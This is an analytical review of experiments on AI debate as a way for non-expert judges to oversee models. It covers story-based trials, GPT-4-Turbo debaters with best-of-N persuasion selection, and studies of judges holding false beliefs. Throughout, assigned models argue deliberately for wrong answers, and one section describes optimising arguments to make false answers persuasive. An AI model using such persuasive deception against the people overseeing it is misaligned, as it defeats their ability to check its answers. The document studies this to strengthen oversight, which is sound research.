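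The software labelled quotations with their position in the story, and the judge noticed gaps between the ones the consultant had chosen. When the judge asked the consultant to fill in one of the gaps, the consultant supplied the words on either side but skipped seven in the middle. The judge insisted on seeing the missing words, which were "hardly anyone wanted to become a changeling". After nine speeches, the judge finished 90% confident in the correct answer. In a debate, the honest debater would probably have quoted that line early.

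Michael and colleagues think the debate errors are easier to fix. For example, one debate about the story "The Avenger" was over whether a man named Robert was conflicted about killing someone or had given in completely to cold logic. The honest debater quoted a line about a tear running down his cheek, and the opponent quoted him describing himself as "a being of logic". The judge guessed that there would be no useful follow-up and stopped after one round, before anyone had asked why a purely logical man would be crying. The judge was 70% confident in the wrong answer.

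The researchers suggest requiring judges to wait a round after the opening statements, and after any change of mind, before ending a debate. Judges had ended the debate at one of these points in about eight cases, a third of those they got wrong. If an extra round had corrected all eight verdicts, accuracy would have risen to about 90%. That is an upper limit, because some of those judges would have stayed wrong.

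Their argument about the 46% of errors with missed evidence is less convincing. They reason that better debaters would miss less, so debate should improve with skill, but they acknowledge that better dishonest debaters would also mislead better. Also, readers who knew the correct answer assigned the tags, and only to debates that ended badly. Honest debaters may have missed just as much evidence in debates they won. Without a comparison to those debates, the 46% shows that honest debaters had room to improve, but not that missing evidence made them lose.

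### How secure is the advantage over consultancy?

When the results came out, some forum readers called the effect small, and one thought the paper was presenting a null result as positive. One of the researchers replied that he saw the result as positive. Each debate took about two person-hours, so the sample was bound to be small. The judge was only missing a story that takes about half an hour to read, and a persistent judge can learn quite a lot from a consultant. These points explain why a real effect might look modest in this experiment, but they don't strengthen the evidence for it.

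The conditions also differed in ways other than the presence of an opponent. Data collection began in February 2023, but the researchers developed consultancy in June and added GPT-4 in July. People joined and left over those months, so the four settings had different mixes of judges and debaters. Most participants were experienced at judging debates before they judged their first consultancy, which could have favoured debate, but consultancies also came later, when people had more experience of the task as a whole.

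In one of two checks, Michael and colleagues looked at whether particular stories or questions largely decided the outcome. If some stories were easy and others hard, verdicts about the same story should agree more than verdicts in general. They mostly did not, but with about three human debates per story, this check could detect only a strong effect.

To test whether the mix of judges explained the difference, the researchers fitted a statistical model that gives each judge an individual level of skill. Judges were still more accurate with human debate than with consultancy (p = 0.0487). For a typical judge, the model's coefficients correspond to an accuracy of about 86% in debate and 75% in consultancy, so the mix of judges probably doesn't explain the difference. The model does not adjust for who was debating or how much practice they had had, so either could still explain it.

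The 2023 study also had no group of judges who saw only the quotations, although quotations were the useful part of the single-turn experiment by Parrish and colleagues. Judges in a debate saw passages chosen by both sides, while those in a consultancy saw passages chosen by one. A better mix of passages might explain the result, but the amount of evidence can't, because the consultancy judges saw more of it.

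Double consultancy did well in the experiment by Arnesen and colleagues, which makes this more plausible, since the judge there saw both cases but no rebuttals. But their experiment differed greatly from one with human experts. Their judge was a version of GPT-4 Turbo that they had trained partly on human verdicts from the 2023 study, and their debaters were copies of Llama 3 8B, a small open model, with two speeches each and no questions from the judge. Competitive human debaters may benefit much more from rebuttal.

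The dishonest debaters may also have been too easy to beat, as Michael and colleagues point out. They may have missed the best dishonest strategies or given up too early. One of the debates that Michael and colleagues picked at random to publish supports this. A dishonest debater who was losing used an entire second speech to ask, "judge have you considered voting for me because it would make me happy", which did not persuade the judge. Accuracy would probably be lower against opponents who never gave up.

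### What changed between 2022 and 2023

Michael and colleagues give three reasons why they found a benefit where the earlier experiments had not. Their debates had no fixed length, the judge could ask questions, and the judge could not read the story. Other things changed as well:

| | Single-turn, 2022 | Two-turn, 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's access to the story | 90 seconds | Up to 5 minutes per verdict | Quotations only |
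| Length | One argument per side | Argument and counter-argument | Until the judge stopped |
| Questions from the judge | No | No | Yes |
| Who argued | Freelance writers | Freelance writers | Mostly competitive debaters |
| Who judged | 194 online workers | 16 selected freelancers | The same people who debated |
| Main comparison | Story and quotations | Story and quotations | A lone consultant |

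All of these changed together, but the 2023 transcripts and figures give some hints about which ones mattered.

The debates averaged 2.7 rounds, which is not much longer than in 2022. If the open-ended format mattered, it was probably because the judge could always ask for another round. The errors made by judges who stopped after one round fit this explanation, but there were only about six such errors.

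Asking questions helped some judges, as in the "Muck Man" consultancy. But it was not enough on its own, since judges also asked GPT-4 many questions and often got the same quotations back.

Hiding the story from judges probably made the largest difference to whether debaters could help. Judges in Parrish and colleagues' two-turn experiment did well without any arguments, but a judge who has never seen the story starts close to 50% accuracy, so almost any honest information helps. Even GPT-4's repetitive debates brought judges to 78%.

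However, none of the three reasons can explain why debate beat consultancy. Consultancy also had no fixed length, allowed questions and hid the story, but it had no opponent, and judges reached 74% accuracy. So the 2023 experiment gives fairly direct evidence, within the limits above, that an informed opponent helps. The contrast with 2022 is harder to interpret, because the two experiments differed in almost everything.

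The change in the main comparison also matters. In 2022, the researchers tested whether arguments help a judge who already has the story and the quotations. In 2023, they tested whether two opposed experts are better than one expert who may be lying. The answers, no in 2022 and yes in 2023, are compatible. If the 2022 experiments had included a lone consultant, debate might have beaten it, and if the 2023 experiment had included a group with only the quotations, debate might have done little better than that.

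A cleaner test would keep the story hidden from judges throughout and vary the other factors separately. It would let only some judges ask questions, end some debates after two rounds, and show one group only the quotations from both sides. This would be slow with human debaters, since the existing 413 sessions took about seven months to collect.

The result also comes from one kind of task, in which the judges had no strong opinions beforehand and the debaters could usually settle a question with a few short passages. In earlier debates on tricky physics questions, Barnes and Christiano found that dishonest debaters could hide their errors in obfuscated arguments. Michael and colleagues did not find this to be a significant problem, but such an argument is harder to build about a short story than about physics. In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Michael (2024) still took the result as evidence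 that developers should use debate for hard tasks once models can argue well enough. He cautioned that it covered only one domain and that a later study with model judges had found no benefit on several other tasks.

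## Do language-model debaters help human judges who cannot see the source text?

Language-model debaters helped human judges in the largest trial so far. Between November 2023 and January 2024, Khan and colleagues had language models debate QuALITY stories before judges who could not read the stories. The judges were right 88% of the time after a debate and 78% of the time after a consultancy. A few months earlier, in the study by Michael and colleagues, judges had been no more accurate after GPT-4 debates than after GPT-4 consultancies.

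### How the trial worked

Khan and colleagues recruited 30 fluent English speakers through Pareto, a platform that finds workers by referral, and paid them $35 an hour. The recruits spent the first week practising on 24 easy questions, learning the answer after each one, and the second week judging 24 hard questions without feedback. The researchers then dropped nine people for often disagreeing with the group or explaining their verdicts poorly. They avoided selecting judges by accuracy because a developer who needed debate would have no answer key for the hard questions. But agreement with the group ranked people in much the same order as accuracy did, so the remaining 21 were probably better judges than the original 30.

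The main test used 47 questions. All the unhurried readers who had tried these questions for QuALITY answered them correctly, but fewer than half of the hurried readers did. No judge saw two questions about the same story. The judges gave 953 verdicts, about half of them on debates. Seven smaller trials had earlier produced another 2,362 verdicts.

Both debaters were copies of GPT-4-Turbo, the strongest model Khan and colleagues had. They wrote at the same time for three rounds, up to 150 words each per round. A consultant could write up to 300 words per round, so debates and consultancies were both limited to 900 words of argument. Software checked whether each quotation matched the story exactly, apart from capitalization and punctuation. The judge saw matching quotations in green and all others in yellow.

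The trial had two formats. In the static format, the judge read a finished transcript. In the interactive format, the judge could comment or ask questions after each of the first two rounds, then waited up to a minute for the models to reply. In static consultancy, where the judge could not ask questions, GPT-4-Turbo questioned the consultant instead.

At the end, judges gave each answer a probability in steps of 5%, with a maximum of 95%. They could not choose 50%, so every verdict favoured one answer.

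### Accuracy with and without debate

| What the judge saw | Human judges | Model judge |
|---|---|---|
| Question and two answers only | 60% | 48% |
| Consultancy | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |

The abstract's main result is the 28-point difference between debate and the unaided baseline. The baseline comes from a separate trial in January 2024, in which the judges gave 480 verdicts on 24 other questions. Those questions may have been somewhat easier or harder to guess, but that is unlikely to account for 28 points. Still, the baseline is easy to beat, because the unaided judges knew nothing about the story.

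Debate's accuracy advantage over consultancy, a harder comparison, was 10 points. The p-value was 0.001 in the static format and 0.048 in the interactive one. Debate accuracy was the same in both formats, and each had about the same number of verdicts, so the weaker interactive result suggests that consultancy did better when a person asked the questions. With about 240 verdicts per group, a simple comparison of two percentages would give these p-values for gaps of roughly 12 and 7 points. Debate's advantage over a consultant whom a human judge can question may therefore be nearer 7 points than 10.

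The earlier experiments had left open whether it helps to let judges ask questions. Here the story was always hidden, and debate scores were identical with and without questions. This surprised Khan and colleagues, because a judge who can ask questions can direct the debate towards whatever is still unclear. Perhaps an opponent already raises most of the points a judge would ask about. The judge also had only two chances to intervene, and questions might help more in a longer debate or with debaters who answer them better.

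The 88% that judges scored with debate is close to the 89% that unhurried readers scored on HARD questions. Khan and colleagues regard 89% as a lower bound on the achievable score, because they had kept only questions that all the unhurried readers answered correctly. If a perfect score was possible, debate closed 70% of the gap between the unaided baseline and 100%, and 45% of the gap between consultancy and 100%.

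Judges were also more accurate when they were more confident. In static debates, they reported at least 75% confidence on 65% of the questions, and their accuracy on those questions was 94%. Judges were underconfident after debates, whereas the most confident judges in the 2023 study were overconfident. The 95% limit on reported confidence explains some of this difference, since a judge who felt 99% sure could not report it.

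Accuracy rose further when the researchers combined several people's verdicts on the same question. With six verdicts, weighted by confidence, it reached 95% to 98%. Each judge had read a separately generated debate, so combining verdicts reduced the effect of chance variation in the debates as well as mistakes by the judges. The experiment can't show which mattered more.

### What went wrong in the other 12%

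The researchers read every session that ended in a wrong verdict and tagged the causes, allowing several tags per session. In 67% of these sessions, the honest debater chose poor quotations. Often the debater never used a line from the story that would have settled the question or refuted the opponent. Some repeated old quotations instead. In 26%, the honest debater did not properly answer the opponent, and in 25% the judge misread the debate or missed key evidence.

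When consultancies ended in a wrong verdict, the reason was usually the same as in 2023. In 74% of these cases, the judge could not get the decisive evidence from a consultant who was defending the wrong answer. Judges also differed from each other far more with these consultants than with debaters.

Khan and colleagues conclude that the debaters, not the judges, limited accuracy. But their error analysis, like the 2023 one, did not count poor quotations in debates that the honest side won. Also, in a quarter of the debates that judges got wrong, quotations could not easily support the correct answer, and a better debater might not be able to fix that.

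### Making a debater more persuasive

Khan and colleagues did not retrain any of the debaters in the human trials. They improved the arguments at the time of writing, mainly through best-of-N selection:

1. The debater writes N different arguments for its answer. In the main test, N was 16.
2. Software checks the quotations in each one.
3. Another model, which cannot see the story, reads each argument next to a dummy reply in which the opponent merely claims to be right.
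4. This model gives the probability that it would choose the debater's answer.
5. The argument with the highest probability goes into the debate, and the judge never sees the others.

In one printed example, the debater had to show that a story's narrator does not regard a man named Gorb as a hero. One argument quoted the narrator's suspicion of a swindle and his curt "Good-by, Mr. Gorb." Another quoted his grudging remark about Gorb's cleverness. The selecting model gave the first a probability of about 99.98% and the second about 95%, so it would select the first. The procedure does not use the correct answer, so for a dishonest debater it selects whichever argument makes the wrong answer look best.

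In a second method, critique and refinement, a critic that has read the story writes several comments on a draft, another model picks the most helpful one, and the debater revises the draft. This worked better than a single unrevised argument but less well than best-of-N. It also made some debaters concede, because a critic could point out problems that a debater with the wrong answer could not fix.

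### Rating persuasiveness

To compare debaters, the researchers used Elo ratings, which come from chess. They entered 20 versions of four models in a tournament of 40 matches, with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. In each match, two debaters argued 291 questions and then swapped sides. The ratings $E_1$ and $E_2$ are the numbers that best predict how often debater 1 wins:

$$\text{win rate of debater 1} = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_2 - E_1)/400}}$$

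The GPT-4-Turbo debater from the main test had an average rating of 141 across three model judges, and a version of the older GPT-3.5-Turbo had −60. Under the rating formula, GPT-4-Turbo should beat that version of GPT-3.5-Turbo about 76% of the time.

Because debaters swap sides, a debater that always won with the correct answer and always lost with the incorrect one would have a win rate of exactly 50%. To win more often, a debater must sometimes persuade the judge of a false answer. A high rating therefore partly reflects skill at arguing for false answers, so more persuasive debaters could have made judges less accurate.

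The researchers tested this by giving each debater one rating for when it defended correct answers, $E^C$, and another for incorrect answers, $E^I$. When two copies of a debater meet, the judge is right whenever the honest copy wins, so the same formula predicts the judge's accuracy:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E^I - E^C)/400}}$$

If the two ratings are equal, the judge does no better than guessing. If the honest copy is rated 200 points higher, the judge is right about 76% of the time. In the tournament, the honest copy's advantage was larger for debaters with higher overall ratings. Pairs of identical debaters then argued 400 new questions, and judge accuracy again rose with the debaters' overall rating. It also rose when Claude 2.1 or GPT-3.5-Turbo was the judge, though less steeply with the weaker judges.

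In consultancy, by contrast, accuracy fell as consultants became more persuasive. Khan and colleagues suggest that developers had already trained these models to argue well for correct answers, so selection mostly improved their arguments for incorrect ones.

### Which of these points come from human judges?

Very few of them do. Model judges produced all the ratings, the whole tournament and the rising curve on the 400 questions. People judged only a few of the debaters:

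| Debater | Rating from model judges | Accuracy of human judges |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo, best of 16 | 141 | 88% |
| Claude 2.1, best of 4 | 79 | Lower than with any GPT-4 debater |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, best of 16 | −60 | About the same as with Claude 2.1 |

The last two rows come from one trial with 519 verdicts on 32 questions. They only weakly support the claim that human judges do better with more persuasive debaters. Human accuracy was almost the same with Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo, although their ratings are 139 points apart. It was clearly higher with GPT-4-Turbo, which is only 62 points above Claude 2.1. Khan and colleagues infer that people and models find different things persuasive. Because the debaters are different models, GPT-4-Turbo may also have helped people by understanding the stories better rather than by being more persuasive.

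The seven earlier human trials give some evidence about persuasion within one family of models. The first used an older version of GPT-4 with no selection or critique, and later trials added progressively more optimisation. Judges' accuracy in static debates was between 86% and 92% across all the GPT-4 trials. It was 88% with the most heavily optimised debaters and higher with at least one less optimised version.

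This doesn't refute the claim, because each trial used different questions and some had only 16. The optimisation may also have been too slight for people to notice. In the tournament, GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-16 beat the same model with best-of-4 in only about 53% of debates. The selecting model was also picking arguments that would persuade GPT-4-Turbo. Accuracy rose less when the selecting model and the judge were different models, and a human judge presumably differs from the selecting model at least as much as another model does.

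### Why did these debaters help when GPT-4 had not?

With GPT-4 in 2023, judges were right 80% of the time in consultancy and 78% in debate. With GPT-4-Turbo, they were right 78% of the time in consultancy and 88% in debate. Debate's new advantage therefore came mostly from its own improvement rather than from a weaker consultancy baseline. The consultants had changed, though. Judges had caught GPT-4 most easily when it defended the wrong answer, but in the later trial, consultants defending wrong answers were the main reason for consultancy's low score.

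Optimising the debaters for persuasion doesn't seem to have been necessary either. Judges of static debates were right at least 86% of the time in the first trial, before the researchers introduced this optimisation. That trial used GPT-4, not GPT-4-Turbo, so the newer model can't be the whole explanation.

Better quotation is a more plausible explanation, since GPT-4 often reused the same quotations in 2023. For the main test, Khan and colleagues told each debater to list useful quotations privately before writing, to attack the opponent's case in the second round, and to defend its own in the third. They found that debaters often just repeated themselves without such advice. Checking quotations automatically probably made less difference, because the 2023 software also showed judges which words came directly from the story.

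Most of the evidence that quotations matter comes from a model judge, whose accuracy fell when debaters could not quote and was highest when debaters gave only quotations, without arguments, much as in the single-turn experiment with human readers. Of the 16 human judges who answered a survey, 81% said they relied mostly on quotations. But no group of people saw the quotations alone, so it is unclear whether the arguments helped the human judges.

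The judges differed too, but lack of skill is unlikely to explain the 2023 result, because the same pool of judges did well with human debaters. Khan and colleagues also fixed the debates at three rounds, partly to keep judges from stopping too early, as some had in 2023.

Chance may also explain some of the difference, because the 2023 figure comes from only 87 debates and has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 69% to 87%. The trials make it unlikely that optimisation or an easier comparison was the main cause, but they can't separate the effects of better prompts, different judges, different questions and chance.

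The 88% may be less impressive than it looks, because models trained to be honest sometimes admit that their assigned answer is wrong, which makes the judge's choice easy. Khan and colleagues made these admissions less common by using tempting wrong answers and rewriting their prompts. They also gave both debaters the same instructions so that the wording would not reveal which one was dishonest. They still doubt whether the result would hold for models inclined to deceive.

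### Trials since 2024

The human result dates from when GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 2.1 were among the best models available, and newer models have long surpassed both. No later trial appears to have repeated the design with human judges. Carro and colleagues reviewed earlier debate experiments in October 2026 and list none after Khan and colleagues' trial. Carro and colleagues' own trial had human judges but no hidden text, and *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested people on real-world claims. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) used QuALITY again with the story hidden, but its judge was a model.

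It is hard to predict how a repeat with current models would turn out. Newer debaters would probably miss fewer decisive quotations, the most common fault in the debates that judges got wrong, but they might also build better cases for wrong answers. Khan and colleagues published their code and human judgments, so other researchers could run the same test with new debaters and judges.

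## Can debate correct a human judge who starts with a wrong belief?

Debate corrects some judges who start with a wrong belief, but consultancy, in which the judge hears from a single adviser, seems to correct about as many. In two studies, researchers recorded what people believed before and after. Between 35% and 45% of those who first gave a wrong answer switched to the right one after a debate, compared with 41% to 46% after a consultancy. Debate's clear advantage was among people who started out right, far fewer of whom gave up their answer after a debate than after a consultancy.

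Experiments with QuALITY stories could not have found this, because their judges started with no beliefs about the questions, such as why a fictional spy sold arms to some Cubans. A person who supervises a real AI system will often have opinions about medicine, law or politics, and probably about the system too, such as that it is usually right. Either kind of opinion can lead to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for, favour and remember information that fits what one already believes.

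### Claims about COVID-19

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* describes an experiment using 121 true-or-false claims about COVID-19, chosen from a collection that experts had checked against scientific articles. The researchers screened 650 people on Prolific, a website that recruits participants for online studies, and selected 34 with mainstream views and 34 who were sceptical of the scientific consensus.

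OpenAI's GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultants and could cite reference sources. A judge first called the claim true or false and gave a confidence from 0 to 100. After three rounds, in which the judge could question the debaters or the consultant, the judge answered again. The researchers kept 448 debates and 448 consultancies.

| Judges' views on COVID-19 | Debate: before → after | Consultancy: before → after |
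|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

The abstract's figures of +15.2% for mainstream judges and +4.7% for sceptical ones are the differences between final accuracy in debate and final accuracy in consultancy. Debate itself improved both groups by about 7 points. The two figures differ so much because consultancy made mainstream judges less accurate and sceptical judges more accurate. The 4.7-point difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.2 in the text, although a figure caption gives p < 0.01, which is hard to believe for so small a difference).

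Sceptical judges started only about two points below mainstream judges in the debates, so a judge's general outlook was a poor guide to whether they would get a particular claim right. For example, someone who believes that masks work may reject the true claim that home-made cloth masks block less than surgical ones. It is therefore more useful to look at the judges who got the claim in front of them wrong than at sceptical judges as a group.

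Those judges were harder to correct when they were more confident. After a debate, 61.5% of the wrong judges with confidence below 40 changed to the right answer, but only 33.3% of those with confidence above 70 did. After consultancy, the figures were 53.6% and 41.9%. Neither difference between debate and consultancy was significant, so these results give no sign that debate is especially good at correcting people who are confidently wrong.

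Debate did leave judges with more realistic confidence than consultancy. The researchers measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between stated confidence and the outcome, where lower is better. Judges scored 0.231 after debate. After consultancy they scored 0.335, which is worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by saying 50% every time.

### Unfamiliar science and technology

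Carro and colleagues wanted topics on which people could form beliefs but would not hold them strongly. They chose ten developments, including mirror molecules, exascale computers and supersonic aircraft, and wrote ten pairs of statements about each, with one true and one false statement in every pair.

A judge first chose between two general statements, for example that people have or have not built aircraft that reliably fly faster than sound. The judge then chose between two specific statements. For supersonic aircraft, the first was that the United States held back an existing market by banning supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the second was that the government had funded exploratory research and dropped it as unviable. Someone who thinks supersonic airliners never existed will tend to pick the second. Overall, the two beliefs matched for about 67% of the human judges.

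Each person then read one debate of three rounds, with up to 100 words per speech, or questioned one consultant for three rounds, and chose again. Claude Opus 4.5, which played every debater and consultant, had instructions to argue from the matching general belief throughout, so the dishonest debater in the supersonic example insisted that you cannot ban something that does not exist. (The honest one brought up Concorde.)

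Carro and colleagues kept 507 responses across five conditions. These are the results for people who judged alone and answered the same question twice:

| Condition | General belief | Judges | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | True | 47 | 61.7% | 70.2% |
| Debate | False | 45 | 20.0% | 44.4% |
| Debate | All | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Consultancy | True | 48 | 60.4% | 58.3% |
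| Consultancy | False | 32 | 37.5% | 34.4% |
| Consultancy | All | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% |

Judges' overall gain in accuracy after debate was significant (p = .028), but the small fall after consultancy was not. Judges with a false general belief gained the most from debate, but their 24-point gain was not significant after correction for multiple tests (p = .163), and their final accuracy was still below the 50% expected from guessing.

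In consultancy, judges' average confidence rose by 16 points, from 57 to 73, while their accuracy slipped. In debate, their confidence rose by 10 points.

### Does the headline result hold up?

Carro and colleagues conclude that debate improves accuracy and consultancy does not. The further checks below are not theirs, but anyone can repeat them from the counts in their appendix.

After the debates, 53 of 92 judges (57.6%) were right, compared with 39 of 80 after the consultancies. The difference of 8.9 points is not statistically significant (p ≈ 0.25, 95% confidence interval roughly −6 to +24 points). The interval for accuracy after the debates runs from about 47% to 68%, so those judges may have done no better than guessing.

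The debate judges also started lower, at 41.3%, while the consultancy judges started at 51.3%. One reason is that 49% of the debate judges had a false general belief, compared with 40% of the consultancy judges. But most of the difference arose because debate judges with false general beliefs initially did much worse on the specific question than consultancy judges with false general beliefs.

The p-value of .028 comes from McNemar's test, which looks only at people who changed their answer. In the debate condition, 19 judges went from wrong to right and 4 went from right to wrong. If debate had no effect, changes in the two directions would be equally likely, and the probability of a split at least this lopsided would be

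$$2\sum_{k=0}^{4}\binom{23}{k}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{23} \approx 0.003.$$

Carro and colleagues adjusted their p-values upwards to account for running many tests, which gives .028. In consultancy, 16 judges changed to the right answer and 18 to the wrong one, so the switching looks aimless.

A before-and-after gain in accuracy can be clear even when a difference in final accuracy between two groups is not, because each judge is compared with themselves. Some judges know more than others and some questions are easier, but these differences affect both of a judge's answers, so they largely cancel out in the change. They do not cancel out when two separate groups are compared. Final accuracy also doesn't show whether a judge learned something or already knew the answer.

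However, a gain doesn't show that the debate caused it. People may do better because they think about a question twice. A group that scores unusually low by bad luck will also tend to score higher when it answers again, and the debate group started well below chance.

In two other conditions, 232 people read a debate and answered again without talking to anyone, before their group discussions began. Accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% in one group of 127 and from 50.5% to 54.3% in the other group of 105. When these people are combined with the original 92, accuracy across all 324 judges rose from 48.5% to 58.6%. The interval around the final figure is about 53% to 64%, which is above the accuracy expected from guessing. The gain from reading a debate is therefore probably real, but nearer 10 points than 16.

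It is less certain that judges change more after a debate than after a consultancy. The difference between the two changes has a p-value of about 0.03 for the original 92 debate judges and about 0.10 for all 324, both before adjustment for multiple tests. The consultancy condition is the weak point because it has only 80 people. Its judges also questioned the consultant in a live chat, whereas the debate judges read a transcript. The consultancy judges earned less on average (£11.48 an hour against £16.93), so they might have been less motivated and learned less from any format.

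### Correcting wrong beliefs or protecting right ones

The published tables and percentages of the two studies imply these counts of people who changed their answers:

| Study and condition | Started right, ended wrong | Started wrong, ended right |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 claims, debate | 43 of 283 (15%) | 74 of 165 (45%) |
| COVID-19 claims, consultancy | 85 of 275 (31%) | 79 of 173 (46%) |
| Unfamiliar science, debate (92 judges) | 4 of 38 (11%) | 19 of 54 (35%) |
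| Unfamiliar science, debate (all 324 judges) | 25 of 157 (16%) | 58 of 167 (35%) |
| Unfamiliar science, consultancy | 18 of 41 (44%) | 16 of 39 (41%) |

In both studies, people with a wrong answer were at least as likely to drop it after a consultancy as after a debate. People with a right answer were at least twice as likely to drop it after a consultancy as after a debate, and those differences are too large to be due to chance. So the evidence that debate protects correct beliefs is considerably stronger than the evidence that it is good at correcting false ones.

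The COVID-19 sessions suggest why. Consultants who were right changed a wrong judge's mind 75% of the time, while consultants who were wrong changed a right judge's mind 51% of the time. In a debate, one debater always defends the judge's first answer, which makes a dishonest opponent less persuasive but seems to make an honest one less persuasive too.

This reading is limited because some first answers were guesses, and a person who guesses twice will often change sides for no reason. If everyone guessed afresh, about half of each group would switch, and the switching rates under consultancy in the study by Carro and colleagues were fairly close to that. The consultants were also wrong about half the time by design, and more reliable consultants would correct more people and mislead fewer.

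The sceptics fit the same pattern. In debates, 46% of sceptical judges who started with a wrong answer changed to the right one, compared with 43% of mainstream judges. Scepticism did not make people harder to correct, at least in this group and on this subject.

### Do corrections carry over to related questions?

If a debate changes what someone believes about a subject, it should also help them answer questions the debaters did not discuss. Carro and colleagues tested this with another 89 people. After a debate on American policy towards supersonic flight, the judge might have to say whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. Anyone who had learned that supersonic airliners existed would have a good clue to the answer.

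Accuracy was 50.6% on the first question and 58.4% on the related one. Because the second figure is close to the 57.6% accuracy of judges who answered the debated question again, Carro and colleagues take it as a sign that the benefit carries over. This evidence is weak, since 58.4% is not significantly above guessing, and the interval around the difference between the two conditions runs from −15 to +13 points, so a large loss would have gone unnoticed. Accuracy did move in the hoped-for direction among people with a false general belief, rising from 31% to 48%, while it fell slightly among people with a true belief, from 73% to 71%.

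### Several judges instead of one

A supervisor's mistaken belief may matter less if other people judge the same debate. Carro and colleagues later combined individual verdicts into 72 groups of three people who had read debates on the same question. The majority vote was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% afterwards. With votes weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Both gains were statistically significant (p = .028).

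These are not new data, because the voters are the same people whose individual answers appear above. Voting mainly magnifies what the individuals already do. If three judges are independent and each is right with probability $p$, their majority is right with probability

$$3p^2 - 2p^3.$$

With $p$ at 57.6%, this is about 61%, close to the observed result. With $p$ at 41.3%, it is 37%. Voting therefore helps if a debate has brought most judges above 50%, and otherwise lowers accuracy. In groups where most members had a false general belief, the majority vote's accuracy rose from 19% to 42%, so it was still usually wrong. In groups where most members had a true belief, it rose from 67% to 83%.

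Discussing the debate with other people did not make judges more accurate. In one condition, people read a debate and then discussed it in an online chat for 3 to 10 minutes, with a neutral coordinator. Their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%, while their average confidence rose from 66 to 71. In another condition, one person deliberated with two language models that took opposite sides. Human accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, a change that could easily be due to chance.

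Confident judges were right more often, as in the trial by Khan and colleagues. Judges whose confidence after a debate was at least 75 out of 100 were right 74% of the time.

### Model judges with assigned beliefs

Language models are cheaper judges than people, and in one comparison some were more accurate. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, human judges were right 70.1% of the time with debate, and model judges without a persona were right 69.8% of the time. Model judges that took on the demographic profile and COVID-19 beliefs of a particular kind of person were right up to 78.5% of the time.

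It would be hasty to conclude that models judge debates better than people do. A model may already know the answer from its training. When Carro and colleagues gave models no assigned belief, Claude Sonnet 4 was right about 85% of the time before it read anything, compared with roughly half for people. With so little to learn, reading debates had mixed effects:

| Model judge, no assigned belief | Before debate | After debate |
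|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B (small open model) | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the rise for GPT-5.2 and the fall for Gemma were significant. Much of the small models' trouble came from the order of the arguments. Llama 3.1 8B was right 83% of the time when the argument for the true statement came first and 42% when it came second. Claude Sonnet 4 showed no such bias.

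To imitate mistaken judges, Carro and colleagues wrote a true or false general belief into each model's instructions. Debate tended to push Claude Sonnet 4 further towards the belief it was given. Its accuracy rose from 91% to 93% with a true belief and fell from 13% to 8% with a false one. GPT-5.2 showed the same pattern. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o improved with both kinds of belief, but with a false one they were still right only 20% and 27% of the time after debate, respectively, compared with 44% for people with false general beliefs.

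The paper takes its title from this contrast between humans, who correct their judgments, and weaker models, which do not. The difference may reflect instructions more than beliefs. Carro and colleagues instructed the model to answer from an assigned point of view, but also to revise that view if the debate gave strong enough reasons. As they acknowledge, a model that sticks to its false belief may just be following the first instruction. That explanation does not apply to a person who actually believes supersonic airliners never existed.

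Adding more model judges did not solve the problem either. Panels of seven were no more accurate than panels of three. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, their accuracy fell from 49% to 44%, mainly because judges that had the right answer switched to a wrong one. Discussion helped only in seven-member panels that mixed models and personas, where accuracy rose from 58% to 64%. Carro and colleagues varied the models and personas together, so either could have caused the improvement.

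### Judges who know what the AI thinks

In the studies so far, consultants argued for the wrong answer about half the time, so judges could infer nothing from a consultant's choice of answer alone. Real supervisors, by contrast, often know or can guess which answer the AI system prefers, and they know that the system is usually right.

Whether debate beats consultancy depends on how often the consultants are right. If the COVID-19 consultants had been right 75% of the time, and judges had responded to right and wrong consultants at the same rates as before, a rough calculation gives a final accuracy of about 72% for consultancy, slightly above the 70% for debate. Judges who always repeated the consultant's answer would have scored 75%.

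In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested people in this position. They told 192 participants that an AI assistant was right most of the time, but not always. Each participant got four two-option questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an artificial language. They gave a first answer, chatted freely with the assistant, and answered again. The assistant, which most of the paper identifies as GPT-3.5, had beforehand answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly, but participants did not know that number.

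Before the chat, half of the participants also read the model's argument for each option. This is much like a one-turn debate without rebuttals. Recchia and colleagues hoped reading both arguments would reduce confirmation bias, since psychologists have found that people judge evidence more fairly when they have to consider the opposite view.

| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People before the chat | 55% |
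| People after the chat, no prepared arguments | 69% |
| People after the chat, arguments for both options | 73% |
| The model alone | 75% |

The chat helped people, but overall they did significantly worse than the model alone (71% against 75%, p = .007). Neither version of the procedure did better than simply accepting the model's answers. The group that saw both arguments did not do significantly worse than the model, but it did not improve significantly more than the other group.

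The arguments did reduce people's trust in the assistant. Going by the average shifts that Recchia and colleagues report, someone who began at 50–50 would have ended up about 83% confident in the assistant's answer without the arguments and 74% confident with them. People who saw both arguments were also more often right when the assistant's original answer was wrong, though this comes from an exploratory analysis and needs to be repeated. Kenton and colleagues had found something similar with model judges, but those judges were less accurate when the supervised model was right. Recchia and colleagues saw no such drop in people's accuracy.

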